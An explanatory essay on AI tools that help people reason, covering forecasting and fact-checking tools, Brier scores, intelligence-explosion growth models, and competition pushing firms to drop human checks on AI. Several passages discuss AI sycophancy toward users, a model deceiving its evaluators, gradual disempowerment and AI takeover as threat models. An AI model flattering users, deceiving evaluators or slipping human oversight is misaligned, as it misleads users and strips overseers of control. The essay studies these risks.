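# AI for Epistemics: Why Tools That Help People Reason Well Might Matter During Rapid AI-Driven Change

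## What AI for epistemics is and the argument behind it

AI for epistemics is the effort to build and steer artificial intelligence to help people find out what is true and make good decisions. "Epistemics" means how a person, group or society forms beliefs, and how accurate those beliefs tend to be. A society's epistemics include a newspaper's rules for checking stories and a patient's habit of searching the web before seeing a doctor.

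*AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines the field in two parts. The first is getting AI systems to give more truth-conducive answers, meaning answers that are more likely to leave the reader with true beliefs, for example by training a chatbot to contradict a user who is wrong. The second is building tools that improve their users' reasoning, such as a browser extension that shows where a statistic came from. The field is also called "AI for human reasoning", the name the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) chose for its twelve-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*.

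### Kinds of tool

A forecasting tool estimates the probability of a future event. A couple choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage could ask one how likely the central bank is to raise interest rates within a year, and get an answer such as 70%, with reasons. A more useful tool would also answer conditional questions, where the probability depends on something the user can do, such as how likely their roof is to leak this winter if they repair it now compared with if they wait.

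A fact-checking tool compares a claim with other evidence as someone reads it. On the social network X, users can already attach corrections and context to one another's posts through Community Notes. *Hackathon categories*, a brief by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Raymond Douglas and Ben Goldhaber for a hackathon in early 2025, proposed extending the idea to any sentence on any website. An AI system would search for relevant information, estimate how reliable it is, predict which of it readers would find important (perhaps by having simulated readers with different biases vote), and display the result beside the text. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes a similar tool, provenance tracing, which would let a reader immediately see where a figure came from and how robust it is.

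Literature-review tools find the studies on a question, pull out what each one did and found, and summarise them. A parent wondering whether melatonin helps children sleep could get a table of the trials, with the size and result of each, instead of the first page of web search results. Some products already do part of this job. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* cites Elicit, Perplexity and Deep Research as examples of software that has begun to automate online research.

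Decision-advice tools help with the choice itself. In one simple design, a person with two job offers describes them to a language model. The model suggests the factors that matter (pay, commute, prospects), a weight for each factor, and a value for each offer on each factor. The person corrects whatever looks wrong. Each offer's score is the sum of its values multiplied by their weights, and it is calculated outside the model so the person can see which weight decided the result. An entrant at the 2025 hackathon built a version of this.

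Work on AI systems' answers often starts with measurement. One target is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The hackathon brief describes how to score it. A tester asks a system the same question several times, with different hints about what the user hopes to hear. A second model grades, from 0 to 10, how much the answers differ, and the tester publishes the grades so people can compare products.

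### Where the idea came from

Several of the field's early texts credit the researcher Carl Shulman. Lukas Finnveden thanked him for many of the ideas in Forethought's *Project ideas*, a list Finnveden released on 3 January 2024. Finnveden's favourites on the list were an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions, and legislation against harmful forms of AI persuasion.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, came across the idea while visiting the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2024, and he too credits Shulman with suggesting it first. That May, he proposed it to would-be founders in *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (Todd, 2024). He argued that an organisation built around AI models improves as the models improve, so if AI progress accelerates, the organisation's ability to help accelerates too. A policy institute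 staffed only by people doesn't improve this way, so it falls further behind the faster AI advances.

Todd proposed that a new firm start with conventional problems, for instance in finance, where it can earn money and credibility. The firm could then offer political leaders a free version, so that they would already be using the tool for other questions when a major decision about AI regulation arrived. One form he imagined was an AI "decision coach" that augments human judgement. He also warned that the next generation of models could make a product obsolete, that a firm that depends on AI companies for access may lose its independence, and that some projects could speed up AI capabilities in general.

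Finnveden published a longer analysis, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), on 23 August 2024. He distinguished work on AI systems' ability to reach the truth, relative to their other abilities, from work on getting people to trust AI-discovered information the right amount. He also argued that the field matters partly because of path dependence, the lasting effect of early choices on later ones. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published on 14 March 2025, groups epistemic tools with tools for coordination between rivals and tools against specific dangers such as pandemics. Forethought suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) should make speeding up such applications a focus.

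### The argument in five premises

On the same day, Austin Chen (2025) posted a copy of Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. It describes a recent event that Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, held with Elicit, which makes a research assistant of the same name. About 40 people attended, and teams had about eight hours to build prototypes. Elicit's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, made the whole argument for the field in an opening speech of a few hundred words.

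The argument is that as everyone rushes to put AI into every part of the economy, the world could change faster than it does today, and people and organisations may make mistakes because they have too little time to think. People will use AI tools to help them make decisions anyway, and eventually "unassisted decision-making just won’t be competitive anymore". The more these tools help people decide wisely, or notice that they are wrong, the better off everyone will be. Building such tools has also become feasible, because models are now good and cheap enough to analyse every news article or check every sentence of a document, and the cost of building a product on them has dropped sharply.

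Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. Change will be fast enough to cause errors of haste.
2. People will use AI to decide, because unassisted decisions will not compete.
3. Tools differ in how far they help people reach the truth.
4. Deliberate effort can change which tools people build and use.
5. Developers can build such tools now.

Stuhlmüller gave reasons for these claims but no data. He was speaking as the head of a company that makes such a tool, to an audience that already cared about the subject. He stated premises 1, 2 and 5 more or less openly. The word "lever" implies premises 3 and 4, since pulling a lever is worthwhile only if its positions lead to different results and someone can move it. The argument depends most on these two premises, because the field would have nothing to do if every tool were equally good at helping people reach the truth, or if the market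 would supply the best ones regardless. If change were slow, better tools would still help, but they would be less urgent.

The claim about haste is that events could move faster than people can think carefully about them. Todd had in mind a hundred years of technological progress in under five. Officials and companies would then have to judge quickly how likely it is that an AI system is misaligned, that is, pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In an essay on how AI could improve or damage epistemics, Forethought allows for a worse case, in which progress becomes too fast for people to follow even with the best available tools. So the argument for tools looks strongest when progress is too fast for people to follow unaided but slow enough to follow with help.

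Premise 2 makes two claims: that people will use AI for their decisions, and that those who refuse will lose out. The first could be true without the second, because people might adopt a tool for its convenience even if it doesn't improve their decisions. A person alone makes an unassisted decision, a person using AI makes an assisted one, and an AI system alone makes a delegated one. Even if unassisted decisions can no longer compete, assisted decisions may not be able to compete with delegated ones either. Finnveden raised this possibility in his January 2024 list, where he suggested that once AI is capable enough to take over all decision-making, people's own beliefs could deteriorate without reducing their influence. Tools that improve a user's thinking would then matter less for who wins, and the accuracy of the AI system's own judgement would matter more.

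Premise 3 holds only if two tools that run on the same model can leave their users with beliefs of different accuracy. For anyone to act on that difference, somebody must be able to detect it. Stuhlmüller called this the key challenge of the day, and asked what evidence would show that a tool improves people's thinking and is not just "a fun UI with knobs to play with". The answer depends on the task. Forethought points out that forecasts are comparatively straightforward to test, because the predicted events either happen or don't. There is no such test for a tool that clarifies a concept, and its users may find an explanation satisfying without understanding anything better.

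Forethought makes the fullest case for premise 4. It expects market forces to produce most valuable applications soon after they become possible, so extra effort is unlikely to bring one forward by decades. Such effort may speed up products with obvious commercial value by a few weeks or months, and tools that are harder to imagine or less profitable by many months or even years. Forethought argues that even a small gain can matter if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. The methods include collecting training data, writing benchmarks, building scaffolding (the software around a model that organises its work on a task), persuading those who control computing power to allocate it to these uses, and removing obstacles to adoption. However, a better general model may erase the advantage of a specialised one. Finnveden's August 2024 analysis therefore favours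 problems that more computing power will not solve by default and that industry has little incentive to work on.

Forethought says that the main constraint on building these tools has changed over about two years. It used to be the quality of the underlying models, but many useful tools could now probably run on existing models and lack only serious development effort. FLF agrees that recent advances have made such work possible, but it thinks the hard problems include method, workflow and usability as well as model capability. A demonstration that works after eight hours is therefore weak evidence for premise 5, if the premise is about tools that a busy official would rely on.

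The writers also differ over whose decisions they want to improve. Stuhlmüller spoke of people and organisations in general, while Finnveden was especially concerned with decisions by AI companies and governments when the most powerful systems first appear. Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend on improving everyone's reasoning or that of the clearest thinkers. The answer affects which evidence is relevant. An experiment in which a chatbot helps novices with an unfamiliar task is relevant to improving everyone's reasoning, but it may be weak evidence about how AI would help a minister with expert advisers.

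### Measuring whether a tool helps

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person alone. Synergy means that the person with AI also does better than the AI alone. Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis in 60% of cases, an AI system in 80%, and the doctor using the system in 75%. The system has augmented the doctor, but there is no synergy, and the AI alone would have diagnosed patients more accurately. Such a result would support the claim that unassisted decisions fall behind, but it would also be a reason to delegate diagnosis to the AI, at least where accuracy is all that matters.

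For forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score: the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. With N questions, forecast probabilities p, and outcomes o that equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the formula is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. For a single event that does happen:

- a forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
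- a forecast of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

If the event had not happened, the bolder forecast would have scored worse, 0.64 against 0.36. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If they believe an event has probability q, their expected score for announcing p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Overstating or understating their confidence therefore makes their expected score worse.

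Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A colleague who says 80% on half the mornings and 20% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, is equally well calibrated and does help people decide. The first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 and the colleague has a score of 0.16, where lower is better.

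## Theory: why deciding without AI might stop being competitive

Premise 1 is that change will come so fast that people will rush and make mistakes, and premise 2 is that deciding without AI will stop being competitive. Both are predictions about a period nobody has lived through, so the case for them rests on growth models, comparisons with older technologies and reasoning about how rivals behave.

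### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how this could affect decisions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the administration would have taken a very different and much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

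MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up while people think at the same speed and institutions keep to their timetables. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But a tenfold speed-up in technology alone would be like keeping the last century's rate of progress while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of institutional delay, they cite the US drug regulator's meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine, which took place almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

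MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a speed-up because AI could expand the supply of research. The effective number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies of an equally able model every year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems will probably contribute as much research thinking as people do within two decades. From then on, AI would account for most of the growth in total research effort.

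More research does not bring progress in proportion, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The model uses λ = 0.75, so doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by about 68%, and β = 2.4, so each advance makes the next one harder. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which represents the normal pace.

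Making progress ten times faster first requires research effort to jump by a factor of about 21.5, which is 10 to the power 1/0.75. Effort must then grow by 40% a year for ten years to offset the rising difficulty, which multiplies it by about 29 more, for a total increase of roughly 620-fold over the decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold each year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the model, that produces more than 300 years of progress.

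The model's weak point is that it treats thinking as the only input. Drug trials take time no matter how many researchers there are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could keep the average high, that simulations could replace some experiments, and that abundant AI labour could design the remaining experiments much better.

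They also try a more pessimistic model, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort because more and more of the work consists of waiting. The same ten-million-fold increase in effort then gives technological growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the roughly 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that the case is no longer clear at this margin, especially since the model doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find.

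Their figures for AI progress date from early 2025. They reported that the length of machine-learning task the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months, an estimate from METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the January table, this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not use its tasks to reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index, which combines many tests,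 rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

### Why the change could spread slowly

These measurements track what models can do on set tasks, not how fast hospitals, factories or ministries change. The main argument against premise 1 relies on that gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, but expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that there are limits on how fast a new method can become a product, how fast people can adopt that product, and how fast organisations and laws can change around it.

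Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with a motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the building around a production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the lag to be longest where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still ran on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex system, built by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This was partly because the model had learned from whether a doctor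 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and by then a warning is no help. Even ordinary use was limited in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because the obstacles lie outside the AI systems. The measurements from METR and Epoch AI therefore support the first step of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument but do not help resolve the dispute about the later steps. Evidence on that dispute would have to come from inside organisations, such as how long an approval takes or how much of a day's work involves AI.

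The commentary *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones. That may be right, but it doesn't support premise 1, which is about haste. If the change takes forty years, officials have time to learn from their mistakes, however strange the technology is.

A weaker form of premise 1 could still hold, because particular people can run short of time even if the whole economy does not speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a case where regulators moved too slowly, and their later essay notes that chatbot companions and the harms of sycophancy surprised most observers. People who make decisions about AI, such as staff at AI companies and the officials who oversee those companies, may face new questions with every new model, long before hospitals reorganise around AI.

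If organisations take decades to adopt AI, they will presumably take just as long to adopt the AI tools that are supposed to help them, such as a good forecasting tool. The worst case would be if those who cause the change adopted AI quickly and those who have to respond to it adopted it slowly. Some of this may happen because, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, rules on procurement and data privacy could keep political leaders from using advanced AI at key moments.

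### How rivalry would push people to use AI

Premise 2 requires rivals and a four-step mechanism, but it doesn't require change to be fast everywhere. Two supermarket chains that buy from the same suppliers can serve as an example.

1. AI lowers the cost and time of a decision. A buyer who used to spend two days comparing suppliers gets a comparison in ten minutes.
2. One chain adopts the tool and uses what it saves. It switches suppliers as soon as prices move, or employs fewer buyers and charges less.
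3. Customers move to the cheaper chain, so its gain is partly the other chain's loss.
4. The other chain copies it or shrinks. If enough chains shrink or close, unassisted buying disappears even if no buyer ever changes their mind about AI.

A political party that needs a week to work out its reply to an opponent's tax plan may lose votes because people have already made up their minds. A state can lose a war if its army is still reading reports while the enemy is already choosing targets.

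Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the same argument for firms and states. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and resource use. They also expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that hand more of this work to AI. These forecasts are about systems more capable than today's, so how much weight they deserve depends on whether the conditions for the mechanism hold.

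The argument can fail as early as step 2, because a faster decision helps little if something else holds the organisation back, as the factory owners found with their new motors. For example, a builder who can choose a site in an hour still waits months for planning permission.

The mechanism also requires real competition. A land registry has no competitor that can take its customers, and a couple choosing a mortgage is not competing with anyone. People and institutions in this position may still use AI for convenience, but they can also carry on without it.

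The results of decisions also have to come quickly. An advertiser learns within hours whether a campaign sells, and can drop a tool that gives bad advice. A pension fund may not know for twenty years whether its strategy worked, and a government that adopts a new policy on nuclear weapons may never find out whether it made war less likely. When results come late, poor decision-makers can stay in place for a long time, and rivals tend to copy whatever looks successful in the meantime.

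Finally, whoever made the decision has to bear the losses. Narayanan and Kapoor blame past races to the bottom on safety, from steamboats to meatpacking, on companies that could push the cost of accidents onto other people. They contrast self-driving cars with social media. People can usually trace a self-driving car's crash to the company responsible. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had deployed its cars more cautiously, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, it is very hard to prove that a company's algorithm harmed anyone, and pressure from TikTok led its competitors to rely more on algorithmic recommendations.

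Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will race to adopt AI carelessly, because most of the accidents would happen at home. But they exclude military AI from their analysis, where the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe should be strongest. Military rivals compete intensely but rarely see results, and much of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

### When the worse decider wins

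Competition alone is enough to make people adopt AI. Whether they make good decisions with it depends much more on how soon they see the results and who suffers from their mistakes. A hypothetical example shows the difference.

Two firms compete for 100 days. The unassisted firm thinks carefully, makes 20 decisions and gets 70% of them right. The assisted firm makes 100 decisions with a hasty AI tool and gets 55% right. A right decision earns one point. The table gives each firm's total if a wrong decision loses one point, and if it loses two.

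| Firm | Right | Wrong | Total if a mistake costs 1 | Total if a mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 14 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Assisted | 55 | 45 | 10 | −35 |

When the penalty for a mistake is small, the assisted firm wins 10 to 8. It is less accurate than the other firm and right only slightly more than half the time, but it makes five times as many decisions. With a penalty of two points, making that many decisions leads to heavy losses. The two firms tie at a penalty of about 1.05 points, so in this example a small change in the penalty reverses the result.

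Now suppose that each mistake causes a loss of two points, one borne by the firm that makes it and one by the public. The assisted firm still earns a profit of 10 against its rival's 8, but the public loses 45 points to the assisted firm's mistakes and 6 to its rival's. Counting everyone, the assisted firm has destroyed 35 points of value and the unassisted firm has created 2, yet the market still rewards the firm that adopted AI.

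A firm with a better tool that got 70% of 100 decisions right would score 40 points if mistakes were minor and 10 if they were serious, beating both of the other firms in either case. If results came quickly, its managers would probably notice over 100 decisions that their tool did better than one that is right 55% of the time. If results took ten years, they would have to choose between the tools on price, speed or how convincing the answers sounded.

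So premise 2 is most plausible for decisions that close rivals make often, such as pricing, advertising and trading. People in AI for epistemics worry mostly about rare decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model or sign a treaty. The results of these may take years to appear, and many of the losses fall on others. Rivalry may still push people to use AI for them, because an AI company that spends a year on a release decision can lose its market. But rivalry gives little assurance that the AI they use will be any good. The percentages in the example are made up, and only experiments can show whether AI help makes people more or less accurate.

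### Whether assisted decisions would lose too

The mechanism that removes unassisted decisions may also remove human checks on AI answers. If a person takes an hour to check an answer that an AI system produces in a second, most of the delay comes from the check. A rival that skips the check can decide faster, and the four steps can then repeat against the firm that keeps it.

In the invented example, an AI system deciding alone makes 1,000 decisions in the 100 days and gets 55% right. A firm whose staff check everything makes only 100 decisions but gets 70% right. If each right decision gains one point and each mistake loses one, the unchecked system wins by 100 to 40. If each mistake loses two, the system loses 350 points overall while the careful firm gains 10. Human checking is worthwhile here when mistakes do enough damage and people catch enough of them. When the system is just as accurate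 without a person, checking only adds delay.

People have largely stopped adding anything to what chess programs can do alone. Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played an exhibition match the following year in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs running three computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, in a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. For a while, skill at working with a program could matter more than skill at chess. That advantage faded as programs improved, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the AI. Chess teams still show augmentation, since a player with a program beats the same player without one, but they show hardly any synergy, since the team barely improves on the program alone.

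This may not carry over to other decisions, because chess has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner within hours, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks reward rapid calculation as much as chess does. They argue that chance limits how accurately anyone can forecast politics, and that trained people with simple tools have nearly reached that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at political forecasting.

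The writer Scott Alexander disagrees. He argues that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and can improve with AI. Forecasting contests can test their prediction. There is no equivalent test for a minister's decision about a treaty, so it is harder to show either that the minister should defer to AI or that the minister's judgement adds anything.

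Kulveit and colleagues think the pressure to remove people will extend well beyond tasks like chess. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that happens without any AI system seizing power. Companies serve customers partly because customers earn wages to spend, and governments look after citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and willingness to obey. These reasons weaken if AI does the work instead of people.

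On this account, firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage to those that hand over substantial control to AI. One reason is speed. Another is that a firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also means following wage, tax and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI.

Expecting AI to take over decisions can speed up the shift. If a bank expects AI to make its credit decisions within five years, it has little reason to train young loan officers now, and young people have little reason to choose the job. Five years later, the bank has fewer people who can spot the system's mistakes, so human checking is worth less than it would have been. Handing the decisions to AI then looks sensible, partly because fewer people were trained to make them.

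Governments could require by law that a human make the decision, and if the rule bound every rival, obeying it would put no one at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such checks will hold. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits lobbying against the rules, and competing states have their own reasons to relax them. Their account relies on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that accounts of this kind assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people could still catch errors that AI systems miss, people deciding with AI's help could continue to outperform AI deciding alone for a long time.

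Like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who must approve every decision will either start approving them without checking or lose to a less careful competitor. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep control by other means, such as testing systems before use, monitoring them for unusual behaviour and building in automatic stops, and that this supervision will become a growing share of human work. They expect market forces to drive most of it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues, however, suspect that AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee closely. The invented example supports Narayanan and Kapoor where mistakes are expensive for the firm that makes them, and Kulveit and colleagues where the losses fall on someone else.

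### What is left for tools that help people reason

If delegating decisions to AI proves more competitive, the accuracy of the AI systems matters more and tools for human reasoning matter less. People would still have to decide what to delegate, to which system, and when to take a task back. There are few such decisions and a mistake in one can do serious harm, which puts them closer to the right-hand column of the table, where careful thought matters more than speed. People also have to make them early. For example, a hospital board deciding whether to let software diagnose patients unsupervised needs a good account of how the software fails before the doctors who could have checked it have retired.

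Some decisions, such as votes, verdicts and declarations of war, will also stay with people because the law or the public requires it. But the people who formally make these decisions may have little influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still decide in name but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says. A tool that helps politicians find the weak points in that advice could preserve some of their influence, if they have time to use it.

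Time may be the main constraint. In Elicit's October 2025 talk *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, Stuhlmüller describes a period of risk and opportunity that starts when AI speeds up AI research and ends with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He tentatively suggests that it might last 6 to 12 months. A ministry could easily spend that long buying software, so it would need to be using any tools it planned to rely on before the period began. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing such obstacles now, so that officials can get AI advice when they need it.

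Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes that recommendation look riskier. An official who learns to trust an AI adviser before a crisis is better prepared for one, but is also closer to letting the adviser decide.

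## Theory: why better reasoning tools might be a lever

Relying on an AI adviser is less dangerous if someone has improved it. This depends on premises 3 and 4, that some tools are better than others and that deliberate effort can change which ones people use. The effort is worth much only if bad judgement is a large part of what could go wrong.

### Unforced errors

Finnveden makes the most direct case that better reasoning would help, in an August 2024 analysis for Forethought. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone with power wants a takeover, but he believes many powerful people underestimate how likely one is. If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his probability of a takeover would more than halve. He reasons the same way about human extinction,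 which nearly everyone with power would want to prevent. He strongly suspects that they could stop the few who didn't.

This figure is Finnveden's personal estimate, given without a model or data. It assumes that the risk of a takeover is substantial to begin with. If a takeover is very unlikely, officials who worry little about it are already about right, and better tools would hardly change what they do.

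The estimate also compares today's beliefs with good ones, which is a bigger improvement than any tool is likely to deliver. Suppose the risk is 10% now and would be 4% if everyone judged it well. A tool that closed a tenth of that gap might lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points, or by nothing if the people who changed their minds were not the ones in charge. It would also be hard to confirm that beliefs had become well calibrated, because calibration is measured over many events and a takeover would happen at most once. Testers would have to use related questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether the next model will deceive the people evaluating it.

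Finally, people have to act on what they believe, and rivalry can stop them. Finnveden worries about races in which the participants see the gap between winning and losing as similar in size to the gap between losing and a takeover. An invented example shows why these stakes matter as well as the probability. A state that stays out of a race is sure to lose it but runs no risk of a takeover. If it enters, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing and a 20% chance of causing a takeover. Let V be how much better winning is than losing, and D how much worse a takeover is than losing. Compared with staying out, entering is worth

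0.4 × V − 0.2 × D

If D is ten times V, entering is worth −1.6V and the state should stay out. Leaders who wrongly put the risk of takeover at 1%, and split the other 99% evenly between winning and losing, would calculate 0.495V − 0.1V = 0.395V and enter. A tool that corrected their estimate would prevent the mistake. But if they think losing to their rival is so terrible that D is no bigger than V, entering is worth at least 0.2V even when they have the probability right.

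Finnveden expects that a state would stop races between its own companies if it saw a significant chance of takeover. He is less sure about races between states, though fairly optimistic if everyone involved put the risk at, say, 20% or more. So his argument is strongest where one government has authority over all the competitors.

### Early choices that last

Developers are building these tools before most of the decisions they are meant to improve are made, so the benefits have to last until then. The argument that they will last relies on path dependence. Finnveden considers this argument plausible but less solid than the argument for importance.

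Better reasoning tools might be a lever partly because people need some skill at reasoning to recognise a better way to do it. Someone with a reliable fact-checker is well placed to notice that a new one is worse, while someone who starts with an unreliable one may reject a better replacement because the two disagree. Finnveden thinks people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear, but when it is murky, they make honest mistakes and can also believe what suits them without feeling dishonest.

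People may also accept a method more readily before they know its conclusions. Two parties that each expect an impartial forecaster to vindicate their tax plan can agree to set one up, but once it forecasts that one party's plan will lose money, that party has a reason to get rid of it. Finnveden would like governments to have a non-partisan agency that uses AI to inform their decisions. He compares it to the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to reduce its own dependence on the president's budget office. In a survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed.

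In its 2026 essay on how AI could improve or damage epistemics, Forethought adds two feedback loops specific to AI. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so the older models' errors can reappear in the new ones. Early products also shape what customers expect. If people get used to chatbots that agree with them, a blunter chatbot may be hard to sell.

Other forces work in the opposite direction. People stop guarding against deception when they rarely meet it, and a government that spreads lies needs willing helpers and tends to provoke opposition. People also adapt, for instance by distrusting a newspaper that has misled them. Forethought expects AI to weaken these corrections, because automated labour can keep up an effort that people would tire of or refuse to join, and because AI may change what people read faster than they can adapt.

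Whether an early advantage lasts depends on how much of it carries over to each new generation of tools. Suppose a good tool makes its users one point better at choosing the next tool, and each new generation multiplies that advantage by k. After ten generations the advantage is k¹⁰ points, which is about 0.1 if k = 0.8 and about 6.2 if k = 1.2. Nobody has measured k for reasoning tools. Forethought's historical examples suggest that k can exceed 1 for a time: the Scientific Revolution, in which good methods helped people find better ones, and cults that cut their members off from doubting relatives. But these examples are well known because the advantage grew so much, so they are weak evidence of how often an early advantage fades.

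A high k would also magnify the effects of accidents and propaganda. It makes early effort more powerful whether that effort helps or harms, so it is a reason to start early only for people who can tell which tools are good.

### Understanding faster than acting

In the October 2025 Elicit talk, Stuhlmüller asks what people could do now so that their ability to understand and steer the world grows faster than their ability to get things done in it, or to disrupt and destroy it. To serve this aim, a tool has to improve the first ability more than the second. One that made epidemiologists and bioweapon designers equally more productive would not help, however much each group learned.

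Finnveden similarly distinguishes understanding from building. Understanding includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for AI to be relatively better at understanding than at building, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. He also wants asymmetric persuasion, meaning AI that is better at convincing people of true claims than of false ones.

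This requires some way to speed up understanding without speeding up building just as much. Finnveden points to several differences between the two. Builders usually find out sooner whether an idea works, and can more often describe the problem with precise mathematics. Technology also comes in parts that specialists can work on separately, whereas a forecast about a war may draw on economics, military history and the personality of one general. Political bias is also usually a bigger problem in understanding. There are exceptions, but Finnveden thinks the two need different enough methods that developers could favour one.

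The same differences suggest that, without deliberate effort, building will pull ahead, because an AI system improves fastest where its developers can quickly see its mistakes.

### Where feedback is scarce

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thinks this is already happening. AI systems think more quickly and cheaply than people and draw on more knowledge than any one person has, yet he finds them surprisingly unhelpful outside fields such as coding and mathematics. He tests them by giving them a paper from an unfamiliar field and asking whether its conclusions are reasonable. He says he still can't get an answer he can trust and sees hardly any improvement from year to year.

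Dai's explanation is the way developers train the systems. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. No program can check whether a thirty-year strategy or a philosophical argument is right. Dai expects developers to extend the method to the hard sciences, engineering and short practical tasks, while philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics lag behind. Manipulation also gets quick feedback, because users reward flattery immediately. He has some hope that the current approach will stall and that its replacement will produce systems that reason better in the lagging fields.

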